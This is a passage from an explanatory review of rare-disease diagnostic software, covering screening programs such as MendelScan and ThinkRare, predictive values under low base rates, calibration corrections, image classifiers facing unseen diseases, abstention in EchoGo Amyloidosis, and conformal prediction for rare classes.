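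The doctor would still see the ranked list for these patients, but might read the missing mark as evidence against the first diagnosis when it only reflects a short record. A display could avoid this by stating whether the mark is missing because the record was too short or because two candidates were too close. If the record was too short, the doctor could examine the patient further and run the program again.

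## MendelScan: screening family-practice records for very rare diseases

Matching programs need the findings that a doctor has recorded for a patient who already seems unusual. Screening programs work earlier, searching the records of everyone at a practice or hospital and flagging the few patients a doctor should review for a rare disease. Hardly anyone in those records has the disease, so most flags can be wrong even when a flag makes the disease much more likely.

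MendelScan, from the London company Mendelian, screens patient records in UK family practices for very rare diseases. It has a separate algorithm for each disease, either a set of fixed rules or a points score, which Mendelian based on published diagnostic criteria and advice from specialists. The algorithms use coded entries, such as diagnoses and test results, but not letters or free-text notes. When MendelScan flags a patient, it names a disease for the doctor to consider but gives no probability. The doctor's confidence in the flag should match its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

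### The 2026 validation

In *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding*, Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 42 MendelScan algorithms for 34 diseases on records from a research database covering 24 million patients at more than 1,100 UK practices. They ran each algorithm on every patient with a diagnostic code for its disease, 39,655 cases in all, and on two million randomly selected controls.

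The median algorithm had a sensitivity of 3.8%, meaning that it flagged about one in 26 patients with its disease. Its specificity was 99.9966%, so it wrongly flagged about 34 of every million people without the disease. The median likelihood ratio was 1,167, so a flag was over a thousand times as common among patients with the disease as among everyone else. The median PPV was only 3.1%, or about one correct flag in 32.

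Mendelian ran the study, and the lead authors work there. They reported low sensitivity, which suggests that they did not hide weak results, but the company also chose the diseases. *Is it possible to implement a rare disease case-finding tool*, which describes an earlier pilot of MendelScan, explains that Mendelian favoured diseases whose signs are likely to appear in family-practice records. The approach would probably do worse on rare diseases in general.

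Results varied widely between diseases. The algorithm for DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that often causes heart and palate defects, found 22.7% of patients, probably because doctors usually code those defects. The algorithm for childhood hypophosphatasia, a bone disease, did poorly because it relies on blood tests that family doctors seldom order for children. The algorithm for alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, which damages the lungs and liver, flagged 679 people per 100,000, compared with a median of 3.7. Boardman-Pretty and colleagues consider algorithms with flag rates that high unsuitable for use.

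For the rarest diseases, even this database was too small. It had only one recorded case of Good syndrome, an immune disorder. The algorithm for fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva, in which muscle turns to bone, flagged none of the 229 patients with that diagnostic code. But the code also covers other conditions, and published prevalence figures suggest that fewer than 20 of these patients had the disease.

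The sensitivities may also overstate how well MendelScan finds patients who have no diagnosis yet. Doctors often record symptoms and tests only after a diagnosis, and the study counted a flag at any date as a success. Most of the flagged patients with Turner syndrome met the criteria only after their diagnosis. Among patients with Gaucher disease who were flagged before diagnosis, the median flag came 170 months early, but that figure is based on only three patients.

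### Why a strong flag is usually wrong

A disease that affects 1 person in 50,000 would affect 20 people in a population of one million. An algorithm with the median sensitivity and specificity would flag 3.8% of them, or 0.76 people on average. It would also flag 0.0034% of the other 999,980, or about 34 people. Its PPV would be 0.76 / (0.76 + 34), or about 2.2%.

Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, as LIRICAL does, gives the same result. Before the flag, the odds of disease are 1 to 49,999. The likelihood ratio is 0.038 / 0.000034, or about 1,118, which makes the odds about 1 to 45. The flag raises the probability more than a thousandfold, from 0.002% to 2.2%, but the disease is still unlikely because it was so rare to begin with.

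With the same likelihood ratio, the PPV would be 36% for a disease at the European limit of 1 in 2,000 and 0.11% for one that affects 1 person in a million. Even if the algorithm caught all 20 patients with the 1-in-50,000 disease, its PPV would be only 37% if it still made 34 wrong flags. To reach a PPV of 50% at the median sensitivity, it would have to make fewer than one wrong flag per million people.

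A 2% or 3% probability of disease can still justify a review. Boardman-Pretty and colleagues point out that the UK's health service uses a 3% threshold for fast-track cancer referrals. The extra work would also be small, because at the median flag rate a single algorithm would flag about one patient for every three practices of 10,000 patients. But a display that labels the patient "high risk", or shows only the likelihood ratio, could lead a doctor to expect the disease when 97 or 98 in 100 such patients don't have it.

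The lack of a flag is very weak evidence that a patient doesn't have the disease. The median likelihood ratio for an unflagged patient was 0.96, which lowers a starting chance of 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 52,000. Nineteen of the 20 patients in the example would get no flag. Boardman-Pretty and colleagues warn against using a negative result to rule out a disease, and a doctor who already suspects one should ignore the negative result.

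### When nobody knows the base rate

PPV depends on prevalence, and for many rare diseases the available prevalence figures differ. Boardman-Pretty and colleagues calculated each PPV twice, once with prevalence from published studies and once with the share of patients in the database who had a diagnostic code for the disease.

Both calculations use the same likelihood ratio, so the two PPVs can be used to compare the two prevalence figures. For Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects the heart and development, PPVs of 42% and 10.7% correspond to odds of 0.72 and 0.12, so the published prevalence must be about six times the coded one.

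| Disease | PPV, published prevalence | PPV, coded prevalence | Published ÷ coded prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams syndrome | 42.0% | 10.7% | about 6 |
| Beckwith-Wiedemann syndrome | 35.3% | 10.2% | about 5 |
| Common variable immunodeficiency | 10.4% | 8.8% | about 1.2 |
| Gaucher disease | 2.2% | 0.5% | about 4.5 |

Boardman-Pretty and colleagues think the coded PPVs are probably too low, because some patients are undiagnosed and others have a diagnosis that nobody coded. But a higher PPV may not be the right measure for a tool meant to find new patients, since it also counts flags on people who already have their diagnosis.

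If the published prevalence is correct and everyone who has the disease but no code for it is undiagnosed, about 83% of people with Williams syndrome are undiagnosed, and a flag on someone without the code would be right about 38% of the time. For common variable immunodeficiency, an immune disorder, only about 17% would be undiagnosed, and the share of flags that are right would fall from 10.4% to about 2%. The real figure for Williams syndrome is probably lower than 38%, because some of the missing diagnoses may be in hospital letters.

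Orphanet's prevalence classes are even less precise. With the median likelihood ratio, a disease listed at 1 to 9 per million people could have a PPV from 0.1% to 1%. At such low probabilities, a ninefold uncertainty in prevalence produces a ninefold uncertainty in the PPV, which improving the algorithm's rules would not remove.

### RareAlert and the correction for a new base rate

*RareAlert* describes a program that does give each patient a score for their risk of having any rare disease. Its developers want doctors to use it at every first visit, and it needs only the patient's age, sex, history and physical examination. To build it, they had ten language models rate each case from 0 to 100, where 100 meant a rare disease was certain. They used solved cases to train a second program to combine the ratings into a calibrated risk, then trained one small language model to reproduce the result.

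The language models' own ratings were far too high. For patients without a rare disease, about a quarter of the ratings fell between 75 and 80 and another quarter between 65 and 70. Training on cases with known diagnoses can correct this, but the corrected scores then depend on the mix of patients in those cases. In RareAlert's collection, 38,737 of the 158,666 cases (24%) were rare diseases, while about 1 person in 17 (6%) in the general population has a rare disease at some point in life.

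Suppose that RareAlert's scores are perfectly calibrated on its own collection. Each score then combines the evidence about the patient with a starting chance of 24%. To use it elsewhere, a hospital can divide out the old starting odds and multiply by the new ones:

corrected odds = stated odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The old base odds are 38,737 / 119,929, or 0.323, and the new ones are 1/16, or 0.0625. The corrected odds are 9 × 0.0625 / 0.323 = 1.74, or a probability of about 64%. A score would have to be about 98% for the corrected probability to be 90%.

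The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so it would not change RareAlert's AUROC of 0.917. An evaluator who looked only at AUROC would not notice that the percentages were wrong.

The size of the correction depends on the share of patients at a first visit who have an undiagnosed rare disease. That share may be well below 1 in 17, since some people with rare diseases already have a diagnosis. The table's last column uses RareAlert's reported sensitivity of 77.8% and specificity of 93.5%.

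| Share of patients with a rare disease | What a 90% score means | PPV of a high-risk flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% (1 in 17) | 64% | 43% |
| 3.5% | 50% | 30% |
| 1% | 22% | 11% |

RareAlert's reported PPV of 82% fits a collection in which about 27% of cases are rare diseases. *RareLens*, a later paper on a larger system that includes RareAlert, reports that share. With 27% as the old base rate, a 90% score corresponds to a 60% probability of a rare disease where 1 patient in 17 has one, so the discrepancy matters little here.

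A more serious problem is that the formula corrects only for the number of rare-disease patients. It assumes that rare-disease patients look the same in both places, and that other patients do too. RareAlert's rare cases came largely from published case reports, while many of the others came from the records of a single hospital. The program may have learned to recognise the style of a case report, which would not help in a clinic. Hospital patients also poorly represent people who see a family doctor with a cough or a sore back.

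*RareLens* gives some evidence that the program does worse elsewhere. On an outside set of 371 rare and 916 other cases, its sensitivity held up at 78.4%. Its accuracy was no higher than 82.9%, so it cleared at most about 85% of the patients without a rare disease, down from 93.5%. If 1 patient in 17 has a rare disease, the PPV at that specificity would be at most 24%, not 43%. The *RareAlert* developers call for calibration at each site. To do this, a hospital would need to follow up a sample of its own patients, including some with low scores.

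A low RareAlert score is stronger evidence against a rare disease than the absence of a MendelScan flag. At RareAlert's reported sensitivity and specificity, a low score would lower the chance of a rare disease from 1 in 17 to about 1 in 68. RareAlert would still miss more than a fifth of patients who have a rare disease.

### ThinkRare's 70%

ThinkRare, a screening program at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario (CHEO) in Ottawa, has a much higher success rate. Spichak (2026), in *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*, reports 21 new diagnoses and a success rate of 70%. ThinkRare applies rules written by genetics specialists to about 300,000 children's records and flags children who may have a rare genetic disease, without naming which one.

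The 70% is the share diagnosed among flagged children who had been referred for genetic testing and had their results (CHEO Research Institute, 2026), so it is not the PPV of a flag. A flag prompts the care team to review the child, and a health care provider then decides whether to refer them. By February 2026, 41 flagged children had been referred to genetics. CHEO Research Institute's *CHEO Hopes to Share World-First AI Algorithm to Diagnose Rare Disease* (2024) gives a rate of five to ten flags a month since early 2024. If that rate held, roughly 125 to 250 children had been flagged by then, and between a sixth and a third of them had been referred.

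Nobody knows how many of the untested flagged children have a rare disease. If none did, the PPV of the flag would be about 8–17%, and if they resembled the tested children, it would be about 70%. Some may still be waiting for an appointment, and doctors may have ruled others out for good reasons. The tested group is also small. Twenty-one diagnoses at a rate of 70% implies about 30 children with results, and the 95% confidence interval for 21 out of 30 is 52–83%.

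Children who are sent for sequencing already have a high chance of a diagnosis. At CHEO, about a third of those referred in the usual way receive one, according to the University of Ottawa's *World-first AI algorithm at CHEO speeds rare-disease diagnoses for kids*. *Exome sequencing early in outpatient evaluation in NCGENES 2* compares its results with three similar studies, in which sequencing diagnosed between 16.5% and 30% of patients. It attributes part of the variation to how strictly doctors had selected the patients. ThinkRare's 70% is well above these rates, so its rules probably do find good candidates, but the rate also depends on the judgement of the doctors who made the referrals.

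ThinkRare's task is also easier than MendelScan's because it looks for any rare genetic disorder, not one specific disease. Between 1% and 3% of children have a rare genetic disorder, according to the University of Ottawa, compared with 1 person in 50,000 for the single disease in the earlier example. For a child with a 1% chance of having a disorder, a flag with MendelScan's likelihood ratio of 1,118 would raise that chance to about 92%. A flag that doesn't name the disease is still useful because one sequencing test covers thousands of genes, so the doctor doesn't need to know which disease to look for.

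In exchange for its high success rate, the algorithm misses most patients. In ThinkRare's pilot, researchers searched nearly 260,000 records and found 15 children with a likely undiagnosed disease, according to CTV News' *Genetic disorders identified by developed-in-Canada algorithm*. If 1–3% of the children in those records had a rare genetic disorder, that would be 2,600 to 7,800 children. Many would already have had a diagnosis, but probably far more than 15 did not. One of the 15 was a ten-year-old boy who had visited the hospital more than 100 times, across six specialties, before testing showed that he had Chung-Jansen syndrome. The rules have much less information to use when a child's record is short.

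### The same rules in Boston

Correcting for base rates assumes that a flag is equally strong evidence everywhere, which may not be true of ThinkRare. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues (2026) ran a modified version of its rules on 175,842 patients at Boston Children's Hospital who had been seen regularly and had no earlier diagnostic genetic test. The rules flagged 2,678 patients (1.5%), a far larger share than in the Ottawa pilot. The flagged patients had only 3.3 times the odds of being in the hospital's registry of children with sequenced rare diseases. This comparison is imperfect because the registry misses children who haven't been tested, but Liu and colleagues note that the rules depend on how Ottawa codes its records.

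For their own program, RESCUE, they trained a model to estimate whether a patient's history resembled those of patients who had received a diagnostic genetic test or a genetic diagnosis. About one in ten patients in the training data was a case, and the model was close to calibrated on held-out patients with the same proportion of cases. They then applied it to a new population, scoring the 175,842 patients as of the end of 2021, and checked who later had a genetic work-up.

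Among patients with a score above 50% whom the ThinkRare rules had also flagged, 26.5% had one. Among patients with scores of 5–10% and no ThinkRare flag, 3.6% did. The scores were too high in both groups, as one would expect if such patients were less common in the hospital than in the training data. But the follow-up was limited, and some patients who needed a test may not have received one. A genetic counsellor reviewed 15 of the high-scoring, ThinkRare-flagged patients with no recorded work-up and judged that 13 met the medical criteria for sequencing. How many of the 13 have a rare disease is unknown, but Liu and colleagues cite diagnosis rates of 25–50% when doctors sequence patients with a suspected genetic disease.

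## Image classifiers shown diseases missing from their training

MendelScan can flag only the diseases it has algorithms for, so a patient with any other disease gets no flag. But an image classifier usually assigns every image to one of the conditions it was trained on. A classifier trained on photographs of 26 skin conditions, for example, would label a photograph of a 27th as one of the 26. Rare diseases are the most likely to be missing from the training set, because hospitals seldom have enough images of them.

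### Why the percentages always add up to 100

A classifier computes a raw score for each disease on its list and then turns the scores into probabilities. The usual conversion, called softmax, is

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k)

Here z_c is the score for disease c, and the sum is over every disease on the list. The probabilities of the listed diseases add up to 100%, as LIRICAL's starting probabilities do, so a disease outside the list gets no probability.

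Suppose a classifier knows only eczema, psoriasis and acne. It gives a clear photograph of eczema scores of 4, 1 and 0, which softmax converts to probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. A photograph of a rare blistering disease resembles none of the three and gets −6, −9 and −10. Softmax uses only the differences between scores, which are the same for both photographs, so this patient also gets eczema at 93.6%. The second set of scores is 10 points lower throughout, which was evidence that none of the three diseases fits, but softmax removes it.

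A classifier may also spread its probability more evenly over an unfamiliar image, and some systems treat a low top probability as a warning. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because it never includes an image for which every listed answer is wrong. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, cite earlier work in which deep-learning models were often overconfident on unfamiliar images.

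### Training on spare rare cases

Roy and colleagues at Google tested whether a classifier could detect skin conditions it had never seen. They had 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, each with up to six photographs from ordinary digital cameras. The classifier could name the 26 conditions that had at least 100 cases each. Another 199 conditions had fewer cases, sometimes only one. These conditions were rare in the collection but not necessarily rare diseases.

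The researchers split the 199 conditions into three non-overlapping groups: 68 for training, 66 for choosing settings, and 65 for the final test. In that test, the classifier had to distinguish 937 cases of the 65 unseen conditions from 1,192 cases of the 26 listed ones.

Roy and colleagues used the spare cases by giving each of their 68 rare conditions its own class and treating the sum of those classes' probabilities as the warning. Adding a single 27th class, "other", would be simplest, but the 68 conditions are unrelated and have no shared appearance for it to learn. Suppose a photograph of an unseen condition gets 30% for eczema and 6% for each of ten rare conditions. Eczema is the most likely single answer, but the rare conditions total at least 60%, so the system would withhold the diagnosis and refer the patient to a dermatologist. They also added a small training penalty for confusing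 a listed condition with a rare one.

| Warning signal | AUROC for detecting an unseen condition | Accuracy on the 26 listed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Low top probability | 0.72 | 69% |
| Distance from the training images | 0.68 | 69% |
| One "other" class | 0.76 | 73% |
| 68 separate rare classes | 0.78 | 76% |
| 68 rare classes and the extra penalty | 0.79 | 74% |
| Combination of five such models | 0.83 | 76% |

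Training on spare cases improved detection without reducing accuracy on the listed conditions. But at ten times the chosen penalty weight, accuracy on those conditions fell to 50.5%, and detection was slightly worse than with the top probability alone.

More rare examples also helped. The AUROC rose from 0.73 with 17 rare classes to 0.77 with 34 and 0.79 with 51 or 68. The number of cases also rose, from 230 to 1,111, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more classes from the effect of more cases.

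With a cut-off that classified 95% of one group correctly, even the best system misclassified 61% of the other. Unseen conditions made up 44% of the test cases but only about 20% of patients in the original collection, so a clinic would have to correct the warning's probability for the lower base rate.

### Scoring how unusual an image is

Developers can compute a distance score without any examples of rare diseases. They take the list of numbers the classifier uses internally to represent each training image, work out the usual range for each condition, and measure how far a new image falls outside those ranges.

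Modelling how cases vary within each condition gave the weakest signal of an unseen disease in the Google study, probably for lack of data. The classifier described each case with 512 numbers, so the researchers had to estimate 512 averages and a 512-by-512 table of relationships for a condition, about 263,000 values in all. Some conditions had only about 80 training cases. Roy and colleagues also point out that most earlier work on skin images tested an easier task, such as rejecting blurred photographs or pictures of something other than skin. A rash missing from the training data can look much like one that was included, so a system that passes the easier test may still fail to flag it.

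Distance scores suit fields in which normal or common samples are plentiful. In 2024, Dippel and colleagues described a detector for stomach and bowel biopsies that they trained only on common findings. It marks unusual tissue and leaves the diagnosis to a pathologist, so it can flag a disease missing from its training data. But a fold in the tissue or an unfamiliar stain can also look unusual, and the score doesn't distinguish these from disease. *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (2025) compares 23 anomaly detection methods, which are already used for tasks like finding defects in manufactured goods, and notes that pathology images pose problems of their own.

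### Finding the most similar known patients

Many genetic syndromes affect the shape of the face. *GestaltMatcher facilitates rare disease matching using facial phenotype descriptors* (2022) explains that an ordinary classifier trained on patients' photographs can only name syndromes from its training set. GestaltMatcher instead uses a neural network to convert each photograph into coordinates, placing patients with similar facial features close together. Its developers built this map from photographs of 17,560 patients with 1,115 rare disorders. A doctor adds a new patient's photograph and sees which patients' faces are nearest.

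GestaltMatcher can match two patients whose disorder was missing from its training, as long as one of them is already among its reference cases. In *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)*, its suggestions included ultra-rare syndromes that DeepGestalt, an older classifier, did not cover.

Matching is harder when there are only a few patients with the disorder to match against. *Two novel cases with PIGQ-CDG* tested GestaltMatcher on seven photographs of four patients with an ultra-rare disorder caused by faults in the gene PIGQ. The researchers hid the diagnosis of one photograph at a time and ranked the other six among 7,459 photographs of patients with 449 disorders. None of the seven had another PIGQ photograph among its 30 nearest matches, and the closest PIGQ match ranked 43rd.

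A rank of 43 out of 7,465 is in the closest 0.6%, so the network did detect a resemblance, but a doctor who looked at only the first 30 matches would have missed it. Patients from a related group of disorders appeared most often among the near matches, which could still have pointed the doctor in the right direction. Closeness is a risky measure of confidence because some patient is always nearest, so this method, like softmax, always produces an answer. For every PIGQ photograph, the nearest patients had other disorders, so a small distance would have made a wrong diagnosis look well supported.

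### General models that can name any disease

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, are not limited to a fixed list of diseases and can name any disease that appeared in their training. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Rare Genetic Diseases From Facial Images Using Visual Prompting*, tested three recent open models on photographs from the GestaltMatcher database. Each model had to list 50 possible diagnoses, estimate the chance that the list included the right one, and say whether the evidence was sufficient.

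For diseases with at least six photographs in the database, the models' 50 suggested diagnoses included the right one for 14.5–16.0% of the original images. For diseases with fewer than six, they included it for 0.6–0.9%. A random list of 50 of the database's 581 diseases scored 12.0% on the first group and 8.2% on the second. The random list had an advantage because it contained only diseases from the test, whereas the models could name any disease. Still, a model that recognised these faces should have beaten it easily.

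Two other results suggest that the models made little use of the faces. When Song and colleagues replaced a patient's photograph with another patient's, the share of lists with the right diagnosis fell by at most 1.25 percentage points. The models also repeatedly named a few well-known syndromes. In the group with fewer photographs, five names made up 71–95% of each model's first answers, although the five most common actual diagnoses made up only 4.2% of the cases. Gemma-4-31B mostly answered Williams syndrome or Cornelia de Lange syndrome.

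The three models' stated confidence was almost useless for predicting whether a diagnosis was correct, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.06. At 16% accuracy, a correlation of 0.06 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55. The probabilities the models assigned to the words in the disease names were no better. All three models labeled the evidence insufficient for most of the photographs, which was reasonable given their low accuracy. But they were not consistently more accurate on the photographs they labeled sufficient, so a doctor could not have used the label to identify reliable answers.

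The three models ran on a hospital-style local computer with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and they saw no medical history. Larger models with more information may do better. But these models could have named any of the 581 diseases, so the fixed list was not what held them back.

### Teaching cases and hospital cases

On some tests, multimodal models do better on rare diseases than on common ones. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RadM-Bench, a set of 720 radiology cases. Half are English-language teaching cases from the public website Eurorad, and 164 of these involve rare diseases. The other half are routine cases from a Chinese hospital, and 31 of these involve rare diseases. Ten models, including GPT-4o and o3, each gave five ranked diagnoses for each case. Radiologists scored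 each diagnosis from 0 to 3 for completeness and gave less credit to those ranked lower, so a partly complete diagnosis worth 2 points earned 1.6 if ranked second.

On the teaching cases, nine of the ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones when they had only the patient's history. o3, for example, averaged 0.60 on rare diseases and 0.37 on common ones. When the models also received images selected by a radiologist, all ten did better on the rare diseases.

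The pattern mostly reversed on the hospital cases. Given the history alone, seven of the ten models scored higher on common diseases. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning averaged 0.56 on common diseases and 0.32 on rare ones. Given the selected images as well, five models did better on rare diseases and five on common ones.

The hospital result is weak evidence for any claim about rare diseases. o3's average over all 360 hospital cases with images had a confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.90, about 0.1 either side. If scores on the rare cases vary as much, an average over 31 cases is uncertain by about 0.36 either side, more than the 0.24 gap for Gemini. The teaching-case result comes from far more patients.

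The difference between the two sets has several likely causes. Editors choose teaching cases to be instructive, so the rare diseases among them tend to look as they do in textbooks, while the common ones may have been included because they looked unusual. The teaching cases are also public and date back to 1999, so the models may have trained on them. Finally, Wu and colleagues defined rare diseases differently in each set, using an American patient organisation's list for the teaching cases and the Chinese government's list for the hospital cases.

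Language is a less likely reason. When Wu and colleagues translated the hospital histories into English, all ten models scored lower, although the translation may have lost information.

The scores may also overstate what the models could do unaided, because in the hospital set a radiologist did part of the diagnostic work by picking the slices that showed the problem. When given frames sampled from the full scan instead, at the higher of two sampling rates, all eight models that could process them scored 5–31% lower. RadM-Bench doesn't measure confidence, and its instructions required exactly five diagnoses for each case, so it cannot show whether any model would abstain when it should.

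### EchoGo Amyloidosis and its third result

EchoGo Amyloidosis, a commercial product from the British company Ultromics, can abstain from classifying a case. It examines a heart-ultrasound video for cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle, and reports that the video suggests amyloidosis, that it doesn't, or "no classification". The US medical device regulator, the FDA (2024), cleared it as a screening tool for heart-failure patients aged 65 and over.

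*Cardiac amyloidosis detection from a single echocardiographic video clip* (Slivnick, Hawkes and colleagues, 2025) describes a program in which five neural networks score overlapping 30-frame stretches of the video. The program averages the scores, converts them into a probability, and reports amyloidosis if the probability is 6% or more. It gives no classification if either of two measures is too high, one based on the averaged scores and the other on how much the score changes during the video. The developers set the cut-offs by weighing accuracy against the number of patients left without an answer.

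Uncertain results are fairly common, and both main evaluations left them out of their main accuracy figures. In the published validation, 363 of 2,719 patients (13.4%) had an uncertain result. Slivnick and colleagues, some of whom work for Ultromics, removed these patients before calculating a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 93%. In the study for the FDA, 163 of 1,164 patients (14.0%) had no classification. The main figures in the FDA summary exclude them, but the summary also gives the results of counting them in other ways.

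| How the 163 uncertain results count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Replaced by the program's best guess | 86.4% | 76.4% |
| Counted as wrong | 72.8% | 76.0% |

The summary's patient counts give a sensitivity of 74.7% in the last row, not 72.8%, and the summary does not explain the difference. The summary gives no such breakdown for the published validation, but the validation's percentages imply that about 70 of the 597 patients with amyloidosis and about 290 of the 2,122 others had uncertain results. Counting these as wrong would lower sensitivity to about 75% and specificity to about 80%.

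Leaving out uncertain patients is reasonable if the reader also learns how many there were, but that number is easily left out too. The section on this disease in *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a 2026 review, repeats the 85% and 93% without mentioning the 363 patients. Ultromics' *EchoGo Amyloidosis* web page gives 84.5% and 89.7% "under intended-use conditions". A rival product, Us2.ca, also excludes uncertain patients. According to Innolitics, which republishes FDA summaries, its sensitivity of 86.9% and specificity of 87.4% come from the 1,434 of 1,647 patients with "confident predictions", which excludes 13% of patients.

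Abstaining did improve EchoGo's answers. In the FDA study, it abstained on 163 patients, 48 of whom had amyloidosis. Its best guess for nearly all 163 would have been amyloidosis, so about 70% of those guesses would have been wrong, compared with 17% of its results for the patients it did flag.

That 17% comes from a study in which more than a third of patients had the disease. The FDA summary also estimates that at a prevalence of 2.2%, only 15.6% of flagged patients would have amyloidosis. Applying the study's rates to 1,000 patients at that prevalence gives the following results.

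| Result | With amyloidosis | Without | Share with amyloidosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestive | 16 | 85 | 16% |
| Not suggestive | 3 | 743 | 0.4% |
| No classification | 3 | 150 | 2% |

A patient who gets no classification has about the same chance of amyloidosis as before the scan. The doctor therefore has to decide on other grounds whether to test further, and should not treat the result as even weak evidence against the disease.

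In the FDA study, 19.1% of Black patients and 13.2% of white patients got no answer, as did 16.3% of women and 12.4% of men. Results from separate videos of the same patient agreed 85.5% of the time when positive and 79.9% when negative.

Slivnick and colleagues also found that the underlying probability tended to be lower than the actual share of patients with the disease. This may be because about 1% of the patients used for tuning had amyloidosis, compared with 22% in the validation. Doctors don't see this probability, only one of the three results.

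"No classification" is also not a test for diseases missing from the program's training. In the training data, the patients without amyloidosis had conditions such as aortic stenosis, high blood pressure and hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. Someone with a different rare disease that thickens the heart wall could get any of the three results. The program abstains when its scores are ambiguous or unstable, but a heart unlike any in its training data could still produce a stable, confident score.

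## Promising an error rate for diseases absent from the calibration data

EchoGo's developers tuned its cut-offs on past patients, which doesn't guarantee an error rate on new ones. Conformal prediction does, and it works with any program that scores candidate diseases, even if the scores are poor. It usually outputs a list of diseases that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate, such as 90% of the time.

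### How conformal prediction sets a cut-off

Suppose a hospital sets aside a calibration set of 99 patients with confirmed diagnoses who were not in the program's training data. The hospital scores each patient as 1 minus the probability the program gave to the patient's actual disease. A patient whose disease got 70% scores 0.30, and one whose disease got 2% scores 0.98, so a high score means the program was far off.

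The hospital then takes the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as its cut-off. Suppose that score is 0.97. For each new patient, the program lists every disease that scores 0.97 or less, which means every disease with a probability of at least 3%.

The promise follows from counting. The new patient's score for the right disease joins the other 99 to make 100 scores. If the new patient comes from the same source as the others, this score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the right disease is on the list. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the score with the rank

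⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The guarantee holds even if the program's probabilities are not calibrated. If the program often gives the right disease a tiny probability, the cut-off rises and the lists get longer, but they still contain the right disease 90% of the time. The guarantee does require exchangeability, meaning that the new patients come from the same mixture as the calibration patients.

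### Ninety percent overall, 20% for a rare disease

The promised error rate is an average over all patients. Suppose that 20 of the next 1,000 patients have a certain rare disease. The lists contain the right disease for 896 of the other 980 patients (91.4%) but for only four of the 20 (20%). That makes 900 of 1,000, so the promise holds. It would hold even if the lists missed all 20, as long as they contained the right disease for 900 of the others.

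A hospital can set a separate cut-off for each disease, using only calibration patients who have it. The 90% guarantee then holds for each disease separately, but any disease with fewer than nine calibration patients has to go on every patient's list. With eight patients, the cut-off should be the score ranked ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores, so it has to be set so high that no score can exceed it. With nine patients, the cut-off is the score ranked ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9, the largest of the nine. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 patients per disease, and an 80% guarantee requires at least four.

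Nine is the minimum, because the cut-off then depends on a single patient. There is a 0.8⁹, or about 13%, chance that all nine come from the easiest 80% of patients with the disease, in which case the lists will miss the disease in at least a fifth of future patients who have it. The promised error rate holds only on average over possible calibration sets. According to *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025), noisy cut-offs of this kind often make the lists too long.

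Most rare diseases have no calibration patients. With a separate cut-off for each disease, the matching program that Jiang and colleagues built would put 7,773 of its 8,553 diseases on every patient's list, because their collection has no patients with those 7,773 diseases.

### Compromises between short lists and rare classes

In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) measured this trade-off on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs in which a few species have thousands of images and many have only a handful. They aimed for lists that contained the right species 90% of the time.

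| Method | Average number of species listed | Species missed at least half the time (of 1,081) |
|---|---|---|
| One shared cut-off | 1.57 | 421 |
| A separate cut-off for each species | 780 | 0 |
| One shared cut-off, with probabilities adjusted for how common each species is | 2.57 | 180 |

About 69% of the species have fewer than ten test images, so the counts in the last column are rough.

The adjustment in the last row divides each probability by the species' share of the training images. Suppose a diagnostic program gives 40% to a disease that makes up 10% of its cases and 2% to one that makes up 0.1%. The ratios are 4 and 20, so the rarer disease now ranks first. Like LIRICAL's likelihood ratios, this ratio measures how much the evidence raises a disease's chance, not how likely the disease is. The 90% guarantee still holds overall, but there is no guarantee for any single species.

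Ding and colleagues also tried blending the shared and separate cut-offs. When a species has too few images for its own cut-off, they set that cut-off to 1, the highest possible score. If the shared cut-off is 0.8 and the separate one has 99% of the weight, the blend is 0.998, and the species appears on a list only if the program gives it a probability of at least 0.2%. With that weight, the average list shrank from 780 species to 7.6. The guarantee drops to 80% overall, although the lists came close to 90% in their tests.

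Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, addressed classes with no calibration cases. They predicted a cut-off for each class from the classifier's internal numbers, reasoning that a class whose numbers are close to those of many others is easy to confuse with them. They tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, by deleting every calibration image for 300 categories. With lists of the same average length, coverage of the worst-served category rose by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0). The gain was 1.9 points on Pl@ntNet-300K and zero on a larger collection of wildlife photographs.

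This method cannot help with a disease that the classifier never learned, because the classifier has no internal numbers for it. The method's formal guarantee also covers only an average over the classes that have calibration cases. Octadion and colleagues found that with fewer than about 35 test images per class, even a method given the test answers could not show an improvement for the worst-served class. Most rare diseases would therefore have too few test images to check whether such a cut-off worked.

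### When the right disease is not in the data

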